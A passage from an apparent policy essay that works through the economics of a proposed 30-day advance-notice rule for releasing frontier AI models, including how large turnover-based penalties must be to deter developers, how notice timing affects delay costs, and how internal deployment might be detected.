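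Developers could give the model to trusted testers and security teams throughout the 30 days. OpenAI's plan also lets companies share models with outside testers before or during CAISI's review. Hospitals could then use the model to look for weaknesses before attackers had access to it.

CAISI would also need a limited exception. If the public notice would reveal a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately, CAISI could withhold that detail for up to 14 days while the maintainers worked on a fix. It would have to record the reason, and the developer would still have to announce the release date.

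### How large the penalty would have to be

The developer in the example has $50 billion in yearly revenue. Assume that the new model would add 5 percent, that the company never recovers sales lost to a delay, and that it cares only about money. A 30-day delay would then cost:

$50 billion × 5% × 30/365 = about $205 million.

The company will give notice only if the expected penalty for not doing so exceeds this cost. A $1 million penalty would be far too small, since the company would earn that much from the new model in about three and a half hours. A penalty of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the company if the chance of having to pay exceeded about 14 percent.

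Much of the delay depends on when the 30 days begin. In the timetable above, the developer finishes its repairs on March 1 and waits until April 1. It could instead send the release notice on January 31, while CAISI is still testing the model, and put the model on sale on March 2. The notice would cause no delay beyond the testing and repairs. Affected groups would receive less detail at first, but an update on February 15 could add the test results and still give them 15 days before the model goes on sale.

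The following table assumes that the paperwork costs $200,000 and ignores it where there is a delay:

| Extra delay caused by notice | Cost to the developer | Chance of paying needed with a $1 million penalty | Chance of paying needed with a $1.5 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 20% | About 0.01% |
| 10 days | $68 million | Even 100% is not enough | 5% |
| 30 days | $205 million | Even 100% is not enough | 14% |

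With a penalty based on turnover, the 14 percent does not depend on the company's size, because a company ten times as large would lose ten times as much from the delay and pay ten times the penalty. The revenue added by the new model matters more. If the model added 20 percent to revenue, the developer would comply only if its chance of paying the penalty exceeded 55 percent. If it added more than about 37 percent, even a certain penalty would cost less than the delay.

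These figures may overstate the cost, because some customers would buy the model a month later and the company would save some computing expenses. They would understate it if a competitor used the month to win customers permanently. A delay does not always lower a company's share price. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on November 30, after the company announced its 14-day pause and said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) linked the rise to that news. But one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of what a compulsory delay would cost.

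Even if the penalty is large enough to deter the company, the notice is worth having only if its benefits exceed the cost of the delay. If 30 days' warning reduced the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by one percentage point, it would prevent $100 million of expected damage, less than the $205 million the delay costs the developer. If the notice overlapped with testing and delayed deployment by only 10 days, the same benefit would exceed the $68 million cost.

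A 14 percent chance of paying should be easy to reach for public releases, which CAISI can see. Internal deployment is harder to detect. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who report violations, and Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as staff. An evaluator with that access would probably notice if hundreds of engineers started using a new model. If a company has no such evaluator, the chance of catching it is unknown.

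A penalty based only on revenue would also fail to deter the startup that spends $2 billion a year on research and has no sales, because 3 percent of its revenue would be zero. The law could base the penalty on revenue or AI spending, whichever is higher. The startup would then risk a $60 million penalty for failing to give notice.
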